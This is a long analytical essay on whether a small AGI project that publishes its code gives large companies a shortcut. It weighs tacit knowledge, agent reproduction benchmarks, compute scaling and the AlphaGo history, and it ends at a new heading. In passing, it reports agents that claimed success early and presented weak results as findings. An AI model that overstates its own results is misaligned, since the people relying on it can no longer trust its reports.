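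Few projects publish anything like this. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research and found that 83 per cent had released their code. Only 38 per cent had released either the random seeds, which fix a program's chance decisions so that others can repeat a run, or the execution traces, which record what happened during it. The sample is small, and the survey was about verifying the systems' claims, not copying the systems. But much of what a reviewer needs would also help a competitor. If a team selected its best result from many attempts, for example, neither can tell from the code how many it made.

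Ding and colleagues also describe the Robot Scientist, which automated experiments on yeast genes two decades ago and routinely logged its hypotheses and their origins in machine-readable form. As agents do more AI research, complete logs should become easy to keep, so projects that leave them out of a release will increasingly be doing so by choice.

Some items in the table protect a small project more than others. A large company already knows more about running clusters and preparing data at scale than a group of ten people does, so the kind of knowledge in Meta's logbook mostly protects large laboratories from small ones. A small project's best protection is probably what it has learned about its own unusual design, especially the alternatives it tried and abandoned. That knowledge protects a group with its own architecture, such as OpenCog or the Thousand Brains Project, better than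 one that trains a fairly standard language model.

### How long the protection lasts

A company can hire the people who have the knowledge. Of the 12 transfers between laboratories that Collins mapped, four involved someone moving for a longer period, for example as a visiting fellow or student. A small project may depend on two or three people who understand the whole system, and losing one of them could end most of its advantage and slow its work. Publishing the code gives a company more people to hire, because volunteers who learn the system well become candidates too.

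People can also write down more of this knowledge. By the time Collins finished his study, one journal article gave scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special machining tool. An American laboratory trying to follow it first telephoned the authors to check that the tolerances were correct, and after the call decided to make the electrodes from a different material. Even very good instructions did not replace the conversation, though they must have shortened it. Once someone has extracted such knowledge as rules, others can copy the rules as easily as code. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, rules that an agent had collected with one language model also improved reproductions by other models, including larger ones.

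Rivals may also work out the knowledge for themselves. A British and a French laboratory each built the more advanced version of the laser within about six months of Origin, though neither seems to have thought of the simpler one.

But tacit knowledge can delay people for much longer than that. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes Russian measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire crystals, which Western scientists took about twenty years to repeat. Collins attributes part of the delay to tacit knowledge and stresses the importance of personal contact between the scientists. In the published version of the study, Collins (2001) notes that much of what experimenters know without realising it is recognised as a field matures.

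Six months and twenty years are too far apart for either case to be used as a forecast. Mainstream AI looks closer to the laser, because thousands of people work on similar systems and many experiments produce results within hours or days. Liang reportedly thinks shortages of AI talent pass within two or three years, which fits this. An obscure AGI architecture may look more like sapphire for a while, since hardly anyone else is trying to make it work. But much of that delay comes from lack of interest, and it could shrink quickly once a company assigns fifty engineers to the problem. Ten years without a challenger therefore doesn't show that a project's system is hard to understand.

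Better AI agents will probably shorten the delay further. The agents in the 40-paper test ran on Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, and stronger models should settle more of the open decisions. They can also run the many small experiments that show which settings matter. They may help less with reasons that short experiments don't reveal, such as why a design that works well today would fail on a much larger problem.

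Tacit knowledge also slows down the people the project hopes to attract. If a company's engineers cannot improve the system from the code alone, volunteers working in the evenings will hardly do better, so the project's few experts have to spend time teaching them. One of the TEA laser's inventors told Collins that conferences and lectures had halted his development work for a year, during which he travelled 86,000 miles. Recorded meetings and good documentation take less of the experts' time, but a company's engineers can use them too.

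## How much published code speeds up copying

Nobody has timed a large company taking over a small AGI project's system, so the absorption and reimplementation times in the head-start model are still guesses. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which AI agents try to copy published machine-learning research, sometimes with the original code and sometimes without it. These experiments are relevant partly because a company that wanted to copy a system in 2026 would probably have agents try first.

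### A hundred papers, with code and without

In the largest comparison, *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (September 2026) gave agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference. They sorted the papers into three tiers by what the authors had released. For each paper, they chose one result in advance, from the cheapest experiment that still supports the paper's main claim. For one paper, the agent had to reach 79.42 per cent accuracy on a standard set of images, within a stated tolerance.

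An agent received the paper, links to everything the authors had released, and up to 96 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. It had to install the software, fix whatever broke and run the experiment by itself. A separate language model graded each attempt from the logs and output files and treated the agent's own report as unproven. Three people also scored the attempts without seeing the model's grades, and their verdicts mostly matched the model's (an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is complete agreement).

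| Tier | What the authors released | Papers | DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced | Best rate of any agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Code, data and trained weights | 34 | 14 | 41% |
| Retrain | Code and data, but no weights | 33 | 9 | 27% |
| Reimplement | No code, though the data are public | 33 | 4 | 15% |

The other three agents were Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Muse Spark 1.2. Muse Spark 1.2 achieved the 15 per cent. Across all four agents, 60 of 268 attempts (22 per cent) succeeded where there was code, compared with 13 of 132 (10 per cent) where there was none.

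Code seems to have helped because the agent could run it. In 58 of the 73 successful attempts, the agent ran the authors' own main program. These were nearly all the successes in the two tiers that included one. Agents without code most often went wrong by writing the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's figures. This happened in 63 of the 400 attempts, 38 of them in the Reimplement tier.

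### Why 41 against 15 per cent is not the value of code

Each tier contains different papers, and authors decided their own paper's tier. Of the 687 papers that Salunkhe and colleagues classified before choosing their hundred, 77 per cent came with code, so authors who released none are a minority and may be unusual in other ways. Some may work for companies that protect their methods, and others may have been in a hurry and written vaguer papers too. Agents might have done badly on these papers even with the code.

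The Run tier also includes trained weights, so an agent can often test a finished model without training it. Comparing the Retrain and Reimplement tiers comes closer to isolating the effect of the code. The strongest agent's count falls from nine papers in Retrain to four in Reimplement, but with 33 papers in each tier, that difference could easily be chance.

Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so the agents they tested were well short of the best available. A stronger agent might succeed more often in every tier, and nobody knows whether the gap between the tiers would shrink or grow. The agents may also have seen some of the released code in training, which would inflate the results for the two tiers that include code.

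Even with code, data and weights all available, the best agent failed on 20 of 34 papers. In 18 of the 136 attempts in the Run tier, agents measured the wrong file from the release. For seven papers, the released settings contradicted the paper. Some software packages would not install on the cluster's processors. In another 76 attempts across the three tiers, the agent carried out the experiment faithfully but got a number outside the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues had no human reproductions to compare with, so they cannot tell how many of those misses were the agent's fault and how many came from random variation or from the paper.

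An older benchmark, CORE-Bench, includes only papers whose code reproduces their results, and Salunkhe and colleagues report that recent models score close to the maximum on it. Agents can apparently run tidy code reliably, but ordinary research code is often untidy. A small project that wants volunteers has to keep its code tidy, which also removes one of the obstacles that stopped these agents.

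Success rates also cannot be converted into months saved. Failed attempts used only 29 per cent of their computing budget on average, so most agents gave up or claimed success early. An attempt cost about $12, so a company could afford a hundred and then have an engineer examine the failures, many of which were near misses. Of the 33 papers with code but no weights, the strongest agent fully reproduced nine and got at least a partial result on 22.

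This also explains why the rates look much worse than the results of the 40-paper test by Li and colleagues, in which agents without the official code came within about 10 per cent of its performance on average. A result 10 per cent below the published one would often count as a failure in RECLAIM, but a company that wants a working version of the idea might find it good enough to start from.

### When a description does almost as well

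People working without the original code have done much better than these agents. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a long replication effort, published by Raff in 2019, that reproduced 162 of 255 papers (about 64 per cent) without using the authors' code. Those papers come from an earlier period of the field, and the effort used a different standard for success, so the figure is mainly of historical interest. It still suggests that missing code more often delays a patient expert than prevents replication.

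A cleaner experiment keeps the system the same and changes what the copier knows about it. In October 2026, *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues) did this with three AI tools from biology. Agents received training data, 12 hours on one graphics chip, and either the abstract of the tool's paper or the whole paper. For the two tools with public code, the researchers also ran the original training program under the same limits.

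On the two simpler tools, the best agents matched the originals on the one score the researchers chose. For one tool, agents averaged 84.5 per cent of the original's score with the abstract alone and 92.2 per cent with the full paper, while the original code reached 89 per cent in the same 12 hours. For the other, whose developers have never released its code, agents matched the score from the abstract alone, so the full paper made no useful difference. No agent clearly reproduced the most complex tool. The original code also failed to train it in 12 hours, so the experiment can't show whether the agents failed because the task was too hard or because they had too little time.

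The first of these results, in which code added almost nothing to a good description, may understate how much code helps. The tool is well known and its code has been public for years. In 17 of the 24 attempts at it, a checking model found signs that the agent was recalling details it had not been given, so some agents with "only the abstract" may have had part of the code in memory. All the agents also received the training data, which a company copying an unfamiliar project might have to collect and clean first.

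I expect a small project's system to be more like the complex tool than the simple ones, because OpenCog-style designs have too many interacting parts to specify in a paper of ordinary length. If so, published code saves the copier a good deal of time, but this is a guess based on three tools, one of which yielded no usable result.

### Running, rewriting and extending

A company can run a published system and get the same results, rewrite it to suit its own software and machines, or improve it. The company has fully absorbed the system only when it has improved it. AI agents have made much more progress on running and rewriting systems than on improving them.

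The fastest known rewrite is of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that agents converted its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. He thinks a small team of engineers would have needed a full year. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation itself took about two days. None of the translated code compiled at that point, and the agents then spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors. Most of the remaining time went on making the program work and pass its tests.

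Sumner is not a neutral source. He created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025 and whose unreleased model did much of the work. But the result is in use. Willison (2026) examined his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found a Bun version number newer than any public release.

The agents had nearly ideal conditions for copying. They had the complete original and a test suite with about a million checks, written in a third language so that it worked on both versions. Sumner spent three hours deciding how to translate each pattern, then supervised the work for most of the 11 days. Whenever one agent wrote code, two others checked it for mistakes. Sumner had the files translated almost line by line, partly so that his team could still recognise and maintain the program. A stranger who did the same with someone else's system would have a working copy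 in a new language but would understand the system little better than before.

Few research systems have a test suite like Bun's, because nobody can write down in advance what a new kind of learning system should do in a million situations. If a project has one, publishing it may help a copier almost as much as publishing the code.

### Improving a system from its public code

The best-documented attempts by agents to improve a published system come from the NanoGPT speedrun. In this public contest, people try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Every record comes with its full code, which the next contestant uses as a starting point.

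Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned 19 of these steps into tasks. They gave an agent the code of one record and measured how much of the next improvement it could recover:

share recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

An agent that cut the time from ten minutes to nine, when people had cut it to eight, would score 50 per cent. Without hints, no agent averaged more than 20 per cent. Given pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) for the change, the best agent recovered about 40 per cent. When it was also given a plain description and a short paper on the change, it recovered 46 per cent.

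In one variation, the agent had to build on its own earlier attempts, and it recovered about 60 per cent of the first improvement, 20 per cent of the second and none of the third. When it started the second step from the human contestants' code instead, it recovered about 60 per cent of the second improvement. For an agent of that generation, one download helped much less than a steady supply of new versions. A project that publishes once might therefore keep more of its lead than one that publishes every week, though the progress of a company's engineers would not fall off as quickly as this agent's did.

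Those agents ran on models from early 2025, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, and later models have done far better. In April 2026, METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, looked at the contest's official history (METR, 2026). Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Four of the records are credited jointly to a person and an AI system. Their gains were small. One, described in *Aster* (2026), reduced the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds. METR judged all four ideas shallow or moderate, but noted that recent human contributions looked much the same and that nobody knows how many failed attempts preceded the successes. One of the AI systems did find that one of the program's settings had no effect, an error that people had missed for months.

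In May 2026 agents also took the lead in a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how agents made about 10,000 runs on the company's idle machines over two weeks. The best run needed 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* then tested 18 models on a harder version in 153 runs, without internet access so that they could not look up anyone's solutions. The models started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, while the latest claimed human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 in just under nine days, closing 81.7 per cent of the gap to that record. Muse Spark 1.2, one of the four agents in RECLAIM, closed 8.7 per cent. This large difference between models is a good reason not to treat RECLAIM's rates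 as the limit of what a large company could do.

None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. The winning changes all resembled published ideas that were probably in the models' training data. Even so, the best agent rediscovered most of what a community had worked out, without access to its latest code. For this kind of work, keeping the code private might delay a rival by little more than a week.

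But the speedrun suits agents unusually well. The goal is to lower one number, each experiment is short, and an agent can tell at once whether a change has helped. A project building a new architecture may have no number that tracks progress towards AGI.

### Research without a score to aim at

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what happens when nobody supplies such a number. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model usage, additional computing power for experiments and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

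The agents did all the engineering without help. Both reviewers rejected the result, giving it overall scores of two and one out of six. The agents started with sensible ideas, close to those of the human authors, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automated reviewers criticised a study's design, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on. They left more than half their model budget unspent, much as the agents in RECLAIM stopped early.

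Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers is still a very small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The team had not yet tested Fable 5 or Opus 5, the two models that did best on the speedrun.

The agents also had no published system to build on, so the experiment is about judgement in general and only indirectly about extending someone else's code. That judgement is much of what published code leaves out. A company's agents don't need it, because they can do the engineering while the company's own scientists decide what to try. Those scientists could then test many more guesses about an unfamiliar design in a month than they could in 2023.

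Agents are therefore probably shortening absorption, mostly by cutting the time engineers spend fitting a system to their own machines. Reimplementation involves more engineering than absorption does, so agents may shorten it more. If so, having the code would save a rival less time than it used to, and the break-even speed-up would fall too. The drop from 41 to 15 per cent in RECLAIM, however, suggests that agents still depend heavily on code. Repeating that experiment with the strongest models, on the same papers with the code shown or hidden, would help settle this.

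### How quickly rivals catch up without the code

In practice, rivals have often caught up with systems whose code they never saw. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) discusses two well-known cases.

The earlier one concerns AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team built a rival, RoseTTAFold, within seven months of AlphaFold 2's first appearance. The team knew AlphaFold 2's general design, but its exact architecture and training methods became public only on the day they published RoseTTAFold. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 per cent on a standard measure of accuracy, against about 90 for AlphaFold 2, and may have used half the computing power.

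Seven months was enough to build something similar, but a faithful copy took more work. Muthupandiyan and colleagues mention that a later project, OpenFold, needed dozens of academics to retrain AlphaFold 2 from scratch. A company that only wants the capability can settle for a similar system, but one that wants to improve on the original's design may need a faithful copy. Published training code would save the most time in making a faithful copy.

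The other case is o1, which OpenAI released in 2024 as the first reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Several other companies had their own within months, some trained with several times less computing power. Epoch AI mentions a rumour that Anthropic did it in about two weeks. It also notes that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the true delay was longer than it looked.

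In both cases, learning that something worked seems to have helped rivals a great deal, because they then knew where to spend their effort. A small project reveals the same information through a convincing demonstration, whether or not it publishes code. The followers were also already experts in the same kind of system, whereas few engineers at large companies have such experience with an unusual AGI architecture.

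Mozilla reports an Epoch AI estimate that open-weight language models in general trail the best closed ones by about four months on average. Mozilla's own calculation from METR's data gives about 4.4 months. The leading closed companies do not publish their training code, so if rivals catch up in four months without it, having the code could save those rivals four months at most. If it saved them two, a company working three times as fast as the leader would take the lead after three months instead of six.

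However, the four months are the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open one with similar scores, not the time it takes to copy a model. During that time the open developers also do their own research, hire people from the leading companies and train on the closed models' answers, which is usually called distillation. Epoch AI thinks distillation may reduce the computing power needed several-fold, and it requires no access to code. Since all of these happen at once, the lag could stay at about four months if one slowed down and another sped up.

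The dates are uncertain too. A closed company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, which makes the followers look quicker than they are. An open developer may also hold back a finished model. Epoch AI assumes, for the sake of argument, that training a new model takes about three months, so much of the four months might remain even if the followers had the leader's complete code on the first day.

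The comparison also lacks a control group. No closed leader has published its full training code, so no one has seen whether doing so would cut the lag to two months or leave it unchanged.

The followers also haven't overtaken the leaders. They advance at about the same pace, a few months behind, and many of them have about a tenth of the leaders' computing power. A small project, by contrast, has to worry about followers with far more computing power than its own.

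## What a large company adds once it understands the code

A large company that understands a project's code can run many experiments at once, train much larger versions and test them on its customers, none of which the project can afford. The head-start model includes all of this in R, the company's pace relative to the project's. R depends on what the company commits to this line of work, which may be only a team of twenty.

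### What the company already knows and owns

How soon the company understands the code depends mostly on its absorptive capacity. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, define this as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and apply it to commercial ends. They argue that it depends largely on what the firm already knows about the subject. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than students who had never programmed, partly because they understood the basic concepts.

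Firms that do their own research make better use of other people's. Learning is harder in unfamiliar fields, and a firm that did not invest in a field early may be unable to develop it later. An engineer who trains language models could probably judge a new attention design like DeepSeek's within days, but would start almost from scratch with Monty's brain-based design.

Hiring one expert only partly solves this. Cohen and Levinthal describe "gatekeepers", employees who follow outside research and explain it to their colleagues, but those colleagues need some background to use the explanation. A company that recruits one of the project's contributors may still need months before a whole team can improve the system.

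Absorptive capacity mainly affects the absorption time. R depends more on what the economist David Teece called complementary assets, the things a firm needs besides an innovation to profit from it, such as factories, distribution and customer support. In AI, these include computing power, data, staff and customers. Suppose a project publishes a new memory design for AI assistants. A company whose assistant already has millions of users can test the design on real conversations and charge for the improvement. The project has the same code but lacks the users and servers to do this.

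### Computing power at the frontier and below it

For language models, there is an estimate of how much computing power matters compared with everything else. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to an equation of this form:

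log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds of a score y are ln(y / (1 − y)), which keeps predicted scores between 0 and 100 per cent. Training compute is the number of calculations used to train the model, and each tenfold increase adds 0.79 to the log-odds. The period effect captures methods that spread through the whole field. The developer effect is the "secret sauce", which can include better data and engineering as well as secret methods. The remainder covers anything specific to one model.

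Dividing an effect by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result gives the equivalent multiple of compute. The period effect for the latest models is 0.69, so shared progress had the same effect as using 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5, times as much compute. A developer in late 2024 could match an early 2023 score with less than a seventh of the compute.

Mertens and colleagues then used a Shapley decomposition, which measures how much of the variation in performance each factor explains, averaged over every order in which the factors can be added. Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32 per cent, developer effects 14 per cent, and shared progress about 7 per cent. The remaining 47 per cent was specific to individual models.

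At the frontier, compute mattered much more. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 scored 84.6 per cent, up from Llama's 30.2, and used about 5,000 times as much training compute. They attribute 77 per cent of the earlier model's performance and 88 per cent of the later one's to scale, and summarise this as 80 to 90 per cent.

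The compute needed to reach a modest score of 15 per cent, however, fell about 50-fold among the main developers. Shared progress and developers' own techniques contributed roughly equally to that fall. When smaller developers are included, the compute needed fell nearly 8,000-fold. Within the same company, after allowing for release date, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

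The frontier result is less certain than the range suggests. It compares two models using a slope estimated from the whole sample, but the slope is lower, at 0.47, for the larger half of the major developers' models. With the lower slope, growth in compute would account for about 1.7 points of the 2.5-point rise in log-odds, instead of more than the entire rise, though it would still be the largest single factor. The compute figures for large proprietary models are also outside estimates, but leaving those models out did not change the main conclusion. The study excludes reasoning models, which have since become standard. When Mertens and colleagues added ten of them, progress at the frontier depended somewhat less on scale.

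### What this means for a small project

When a project that trains language models publishes a general improvement, a large company will probably benefit fully from it. Suppose the project has a tenth of the company's computing power and finds a way to make training five times as efficient. If it keeps the method secret, it can train as though it had half the company's computing power. Once the company adopts the method too, the project's effective computing power is again a tenth of the company's.

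The company may also already use its compute more efficiently than a small project does. Every major developer in the MIT study had a higher estimated efficiency than the small developers, from 2.3 times as high for DeepSeek to about 60 times for Microsoft. The estimates for DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are imprecise enough that there may be no real difference, but nothing in them suggests that small groups make up for their lack of chips with better methods. Small groups have a better chance below the frontier, where a clever method can produce a small, cheap and useful model that may win them users but does not put them ahead in a race to AGI.

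These figures may not apply to a project with its own architecture. The slope of 0.79 describes how language models' test scores rise with training compute, and OpenCog and Monty may have different slopes. The project can get an early indication of its own slope by running its system at several sizes, but if scores stay flat at small sizes, they might still rise at a thousand times the size.

Even if the system gains little from being larger, the company can use its machines to try more ideas. Epoch AI reports that AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on experiments rather than final training runs. A project that can test two versions of a component each week may face a company that tests fifty. The advantage is smaller if the results take longer to understand than to get, since extra chips do not help much with understanding them.

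### Copying works in both directions

Epoch AI thinks developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power probably cannot catch up by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on their models' answers. The main reason is that the leaders benefit from many of the same things. A method that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves a tenfold gap unchanged. Leading companies read the academic literature, and they can copy from smaller developers, especially those that publish their models.

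Some inventions help large companies more than small projects. According to Epoch AI, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings larger efficiency gains as training compute increases. If a small project published the code for a similar invention, the company with the most chips would gain the most from it.

Copying does not seem to remove the need for experiments either. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers that together spent less than a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic in 2025, still put much more of that spending into experiments than into final training runs. If they could learn everything they needed from the leaders, they could presumably skip many of those experiments. Epoch AI also cites an estimate from economics that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3 per cent when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10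 per cent. Epoch AI notes that the estimate is not directly comparable, but an effect of that size seems far too small to offset a tenfold disadvantage in compute spending.

Distillation probably helps the smaller developer more, but Epoch AI doubts that it closes the whole gap. A small project can use distillation whether or not it publishes its own code, so this benefit is not an argument for publishing.

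Epoch AI notes that having few chips pushes developers towards efficient methods and risky ideas, while a company planning an enormous training run has good reason to stick to what works. But it also points out that modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. Epoch AI calls its evidence limited and does not rule out that another breakthrough of that size could let a smaller developer compete.

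### Who took what in computer Go

A commenter on Goertzel's 2016 post thought that a paper from the University of Edinburgh had supplied the missing piece for a professional-level computer Go program, and that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was well prepared to use it. The published papers support the claim about DeepMind better than the claim about the Edinburgh paper, so this is a weaker example of a company exploiting a small group's idea than it first appears.

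In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board and try to surround territory. The best programs of 2014 used Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses a move by simulating large numbers of games from the current position. They played as well as strong amateurs but could not match professionals. In *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, Clark and Storkey (2014) trained a neural network to predict experts' moves from the position alone, without looking ahead. It beat GNU Go, a traditional program, in more than 85 per cent of games, and Fuego, a stronger program that used search, in 12 to 14 per cent.

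Their paper gives the network's layers, inputs and training settings but does not mention a code release. The case is therefore about publishing a method, and it cannot show what working code would have added.

DeepMind had already done much the same work. In the same month as Clark and Storkey's Edinburgh paper, Maddison, Huang and colleagues described a larger network in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014). They say in a footnote that they learned of the Edinburgh work after finishing their research, and that Clark and Storkey had reached a similar approach independently. They had also begun to combine the network with tree search. Thirteen months later, Silver, Huang and colleagues presented AlphaGo in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016). It was the first program to beat a professional on the full board without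 a handicap.

| | Clark and Storkey | Maddison and colleagues | Silver and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | December 2014 | December 2014 | January 2016 |
| Layers in the move-prediction network | 8 | 12 | 13 |
| Expert moves predicted correctly | 44.4% | 55% | 57.0% |
| Hardware for training that network | One graphics chip for four days | 50 graphics chips, then one for fine-tuning | 50 graphics chips for about three weeks |
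| Use of search | None | An early trial | Full search, with a second network to judge positions |

DeepMind and Google also had people who knew computer Go. Silver had worked on MoGo, the first strong program to use Monte Carlo search. Huang had published research on computer Go and was a 6 dan amateur, a very high rank. Sutskever, by then at Google Brain, had co-written a 2008 paper on predicting Go moves. Clark and Storkey, at Edinburgh, followed that paper's way of encoding the board, so some of their knowledge had come from a future Google researcher. The team could have understood almost any new paper on the subject immediately, which is an example of what Cohen and Levinthal call absorptive capacity.

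Clark and Storkey said they had limited the size of their networks to keep training short. They suggested trying larger networks, reinforcement learning (learning from the results of the program's own attempts) and adding the network to a search program. DeepMind did all three. AlphaGo's move-prediction network improved by playing against earlier versions of itself, and a second network learned to predict who would win, using 30 million positions that each came from a different self-play game. On 50 chips, the self-play training took a day and training the second network took a week. Including the first stage, training took about 1,450 chip-days, roughly 360 times the four used for the Edinburgh network, ignoring differences between the chips.

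During play, AlphaGo's new networks and the way it combined them with search mattered more than additional machines. On a single machine, it won 494 of 495 games against other programs. It scored 2,890 on a rating scale where a 230-point lead means winning about 79 per cent of games, while the best commercial program scored 1,929. A version using 176 graphics chips instead of eight reached 3,140. However, training the networks had also required many chips.

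One of Edinburgh's most useful techniques did not help DeepMind. Clark and Storkey forced their network to treat mirror-image positions alike, and leaving this constraint out of a medium-sized network lowered its accuracy by nearly two percentage points. Maddison and colleagues found that a similar constraint helped a three-layer network but made no difference to a six-layer one. Silver and colleagues say such a constraint harms larger networks because it stops them recognising asymmetric patterns. A small project may likewise publish improvements that mainly help people who cannot afford a large system.

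If Clark and Storkey had kept their results to themselves, DeepMind would probably have built AlphaGo just as quickly. Secrecy would therefore not have helped them in the race, and the case is weak evidence that companies win by taking small groups' work. AlphaGo did beat the European champion 5–0 in October 2015, ten months after both papers, which is good evidence that a prepared company can take an idea much further within a year.

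### Why a company might not use its advantage

A company can overlook outside research even when it has staff who could understand it. Cohen and Levinthal warn that a group whose members all share a specialised language may stop absorbing ideas from elsewhere, a problem often called the not-invented-here syndrome. They cite a 1982 study by Katz and Allen, which found that project groups communicated less with outsiders the longer their members had worked together. That study predates today's AI companies by decades, so it shows only that the problem occurs in research organisations.

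Before publishing, the DeepMind team compared its results with those in Clark and Storkey's Edinburgh paper, which was easy because both groups had used a standard set of games and a common opponent. An AGI architecture without a score on a familiar benchmark is easier to overlook. A commenter under Goertzel's post complained that deep-learning experts were ignoring Bayesian Program Learning, which can learn from a single example and which the commenter said could replace everything they did. The commenter gave no evidence for this, and deep learning still dominates ten years later, so the experts may have had good reasons to ignore the method.

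A large company's commitment to another approach can protect a project even if the company notices it. The company may keep its best people and most of its chips on its main product and give the new architecture to a small team. If that team needs 18 months to absorb the code and then works only 1.2 times as fast as the project, the project stays ahead for nine years, compared with 27 months when R is 3. But managers can enlarge a promising team at any time. The project would then lose most of that protection, and the company would already have people who understand the system.

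Sometimes the company needs the authors. Maddison listed the University of Toronto as his affiliation on the December 2014 paper and DeepMind on the AlphaGo paper. Neither Clark nor Storkey is among the AlphaGo paper's 20 authors, so the company evidently did not need them. A project with a more unusual system might have more bargaining power, but it would have to compete with the company's pay. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as at DeepSeek even after adjusting for purchasing power.

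Finally, a breakthrough might attract enough money to reduce R, as Goertzel expected. This helps more when the original gap is smaller. Suppose absorption takes 18 months and the project raises enough to quadruple its computing power, which on Gan's assumption doubles its pace. Against a company with a hundred times its original computing power, R falls from 10 to 5 and the head start grows only from 20 months to 22.5. Against a company with ten times its original computing power, R falls from about 3.2 to 1.6 and the head start grows from 26 months to 49.

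These figures assume that the project has the money and the machines it pays for on the day it publishes. If both arrive a year later, the head start against the company with ten times the computing power is about 39 months.

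## What the small project gets back

Publication can speed up a small project by helping it raise money. Outsiders may also contribute code, find errors, run independent tests, build compatible tools or join the staff. But the project's own people have to spend time on all of this, so g, the fraction by which publication speeds up the project, is measured after subtracting that time.

### Why inventors give their work away

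In 1812 the engineer Richard Trevithick developed a new high-pressure steam engine and let anyone use the design for free. *Why Users Often Freely Reveal Their Innovations* (von Hippel, 2005) reports that it soon became the basic design for pumping out mines in Cornwall. Many mine engineers improved it and published their improvements in a monthly journal that a group of mine managers had founded.

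Harhoff and colleagues call this free revealing, which means that an innovator voluntarily gives up all intellectual property rights to information and lets anyone have it without direct payment. They count copyleft software as free revealing, although its licence stops others from building it into closed commercial products.

Innovators who share their work freely may get an improved version back or gain a reputation. If enough people adopt the invention, it can become an informal standard that suits its inventor's circumstances. Secrecy may also be worth little because other people know something similar. In a study of an online help forum for the Apache web server, which von Hippel co-wrote, 61 per cent of the less frequent helpers thought that many others could have answered the same question.

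The Technicon Corporation, which made blood analysers, got something close to what an open AGI project hopes for. Its analysers were modular, so laboratory staff could modify them cheaply. The staff invented and published new tests and hardware, and the company adopted more than 20 of these without paying. However, most of the inventors worked in publicly supported laboratories and competed with each other for scientific credit rather than customers. Competition seems to make people less generous. Von Hippel describes four communities of sports enthusiasts, and innovators in the two more competitive ones were less willing to share, though still quite willing.

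All these inventors also needed what they were improving. A laboratory that improved a blood test could use it the next day. An unfinished AGI system may not do anything useful yet, so its contributors have to care about the research itself, which probably means there are far fewer of them.

### Contributions, errors and independent tests

Many of the people who contribute to an open project contribute very little. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Pinto and colleagues of popular projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. In that study, casual contributors made up 48.98 per cent of contributors but made only 1.73 per cent of commits, or recorded changes. The average regular contributor therefore made about 55 times as many commits as the average casual one. A project with 200 contributors may depend on a handful of them, and it could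 lose most of its outside help if two of those people found new jobs.

Casual users can still help by finding errors. *From OSS to Open Source AI* (Ye and Zhou, 2026) reports that in a sample of discussions on popular software projects, 42.7 per cent were bug reports and 28.2 per cent were suggestions. But people mostly find errors by running a system on something its authors did not try. Errors can survive even in code that many people read, as the setting that did nothing in the NanoGPT program shows.

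Independent tests may also save the project months of work on a bad idea, if an outside group tries the system on a new problem and it fails. If it succeeds, funders will probably trust the outside group's result more than the project's own. Such tests don't work when nobody agrees on what the system should be able to do, because the outside group then cannot tell whether a failure comes from a flaw in the idea or from setting the program up wrongly.

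### TensorFlow and PyTorch

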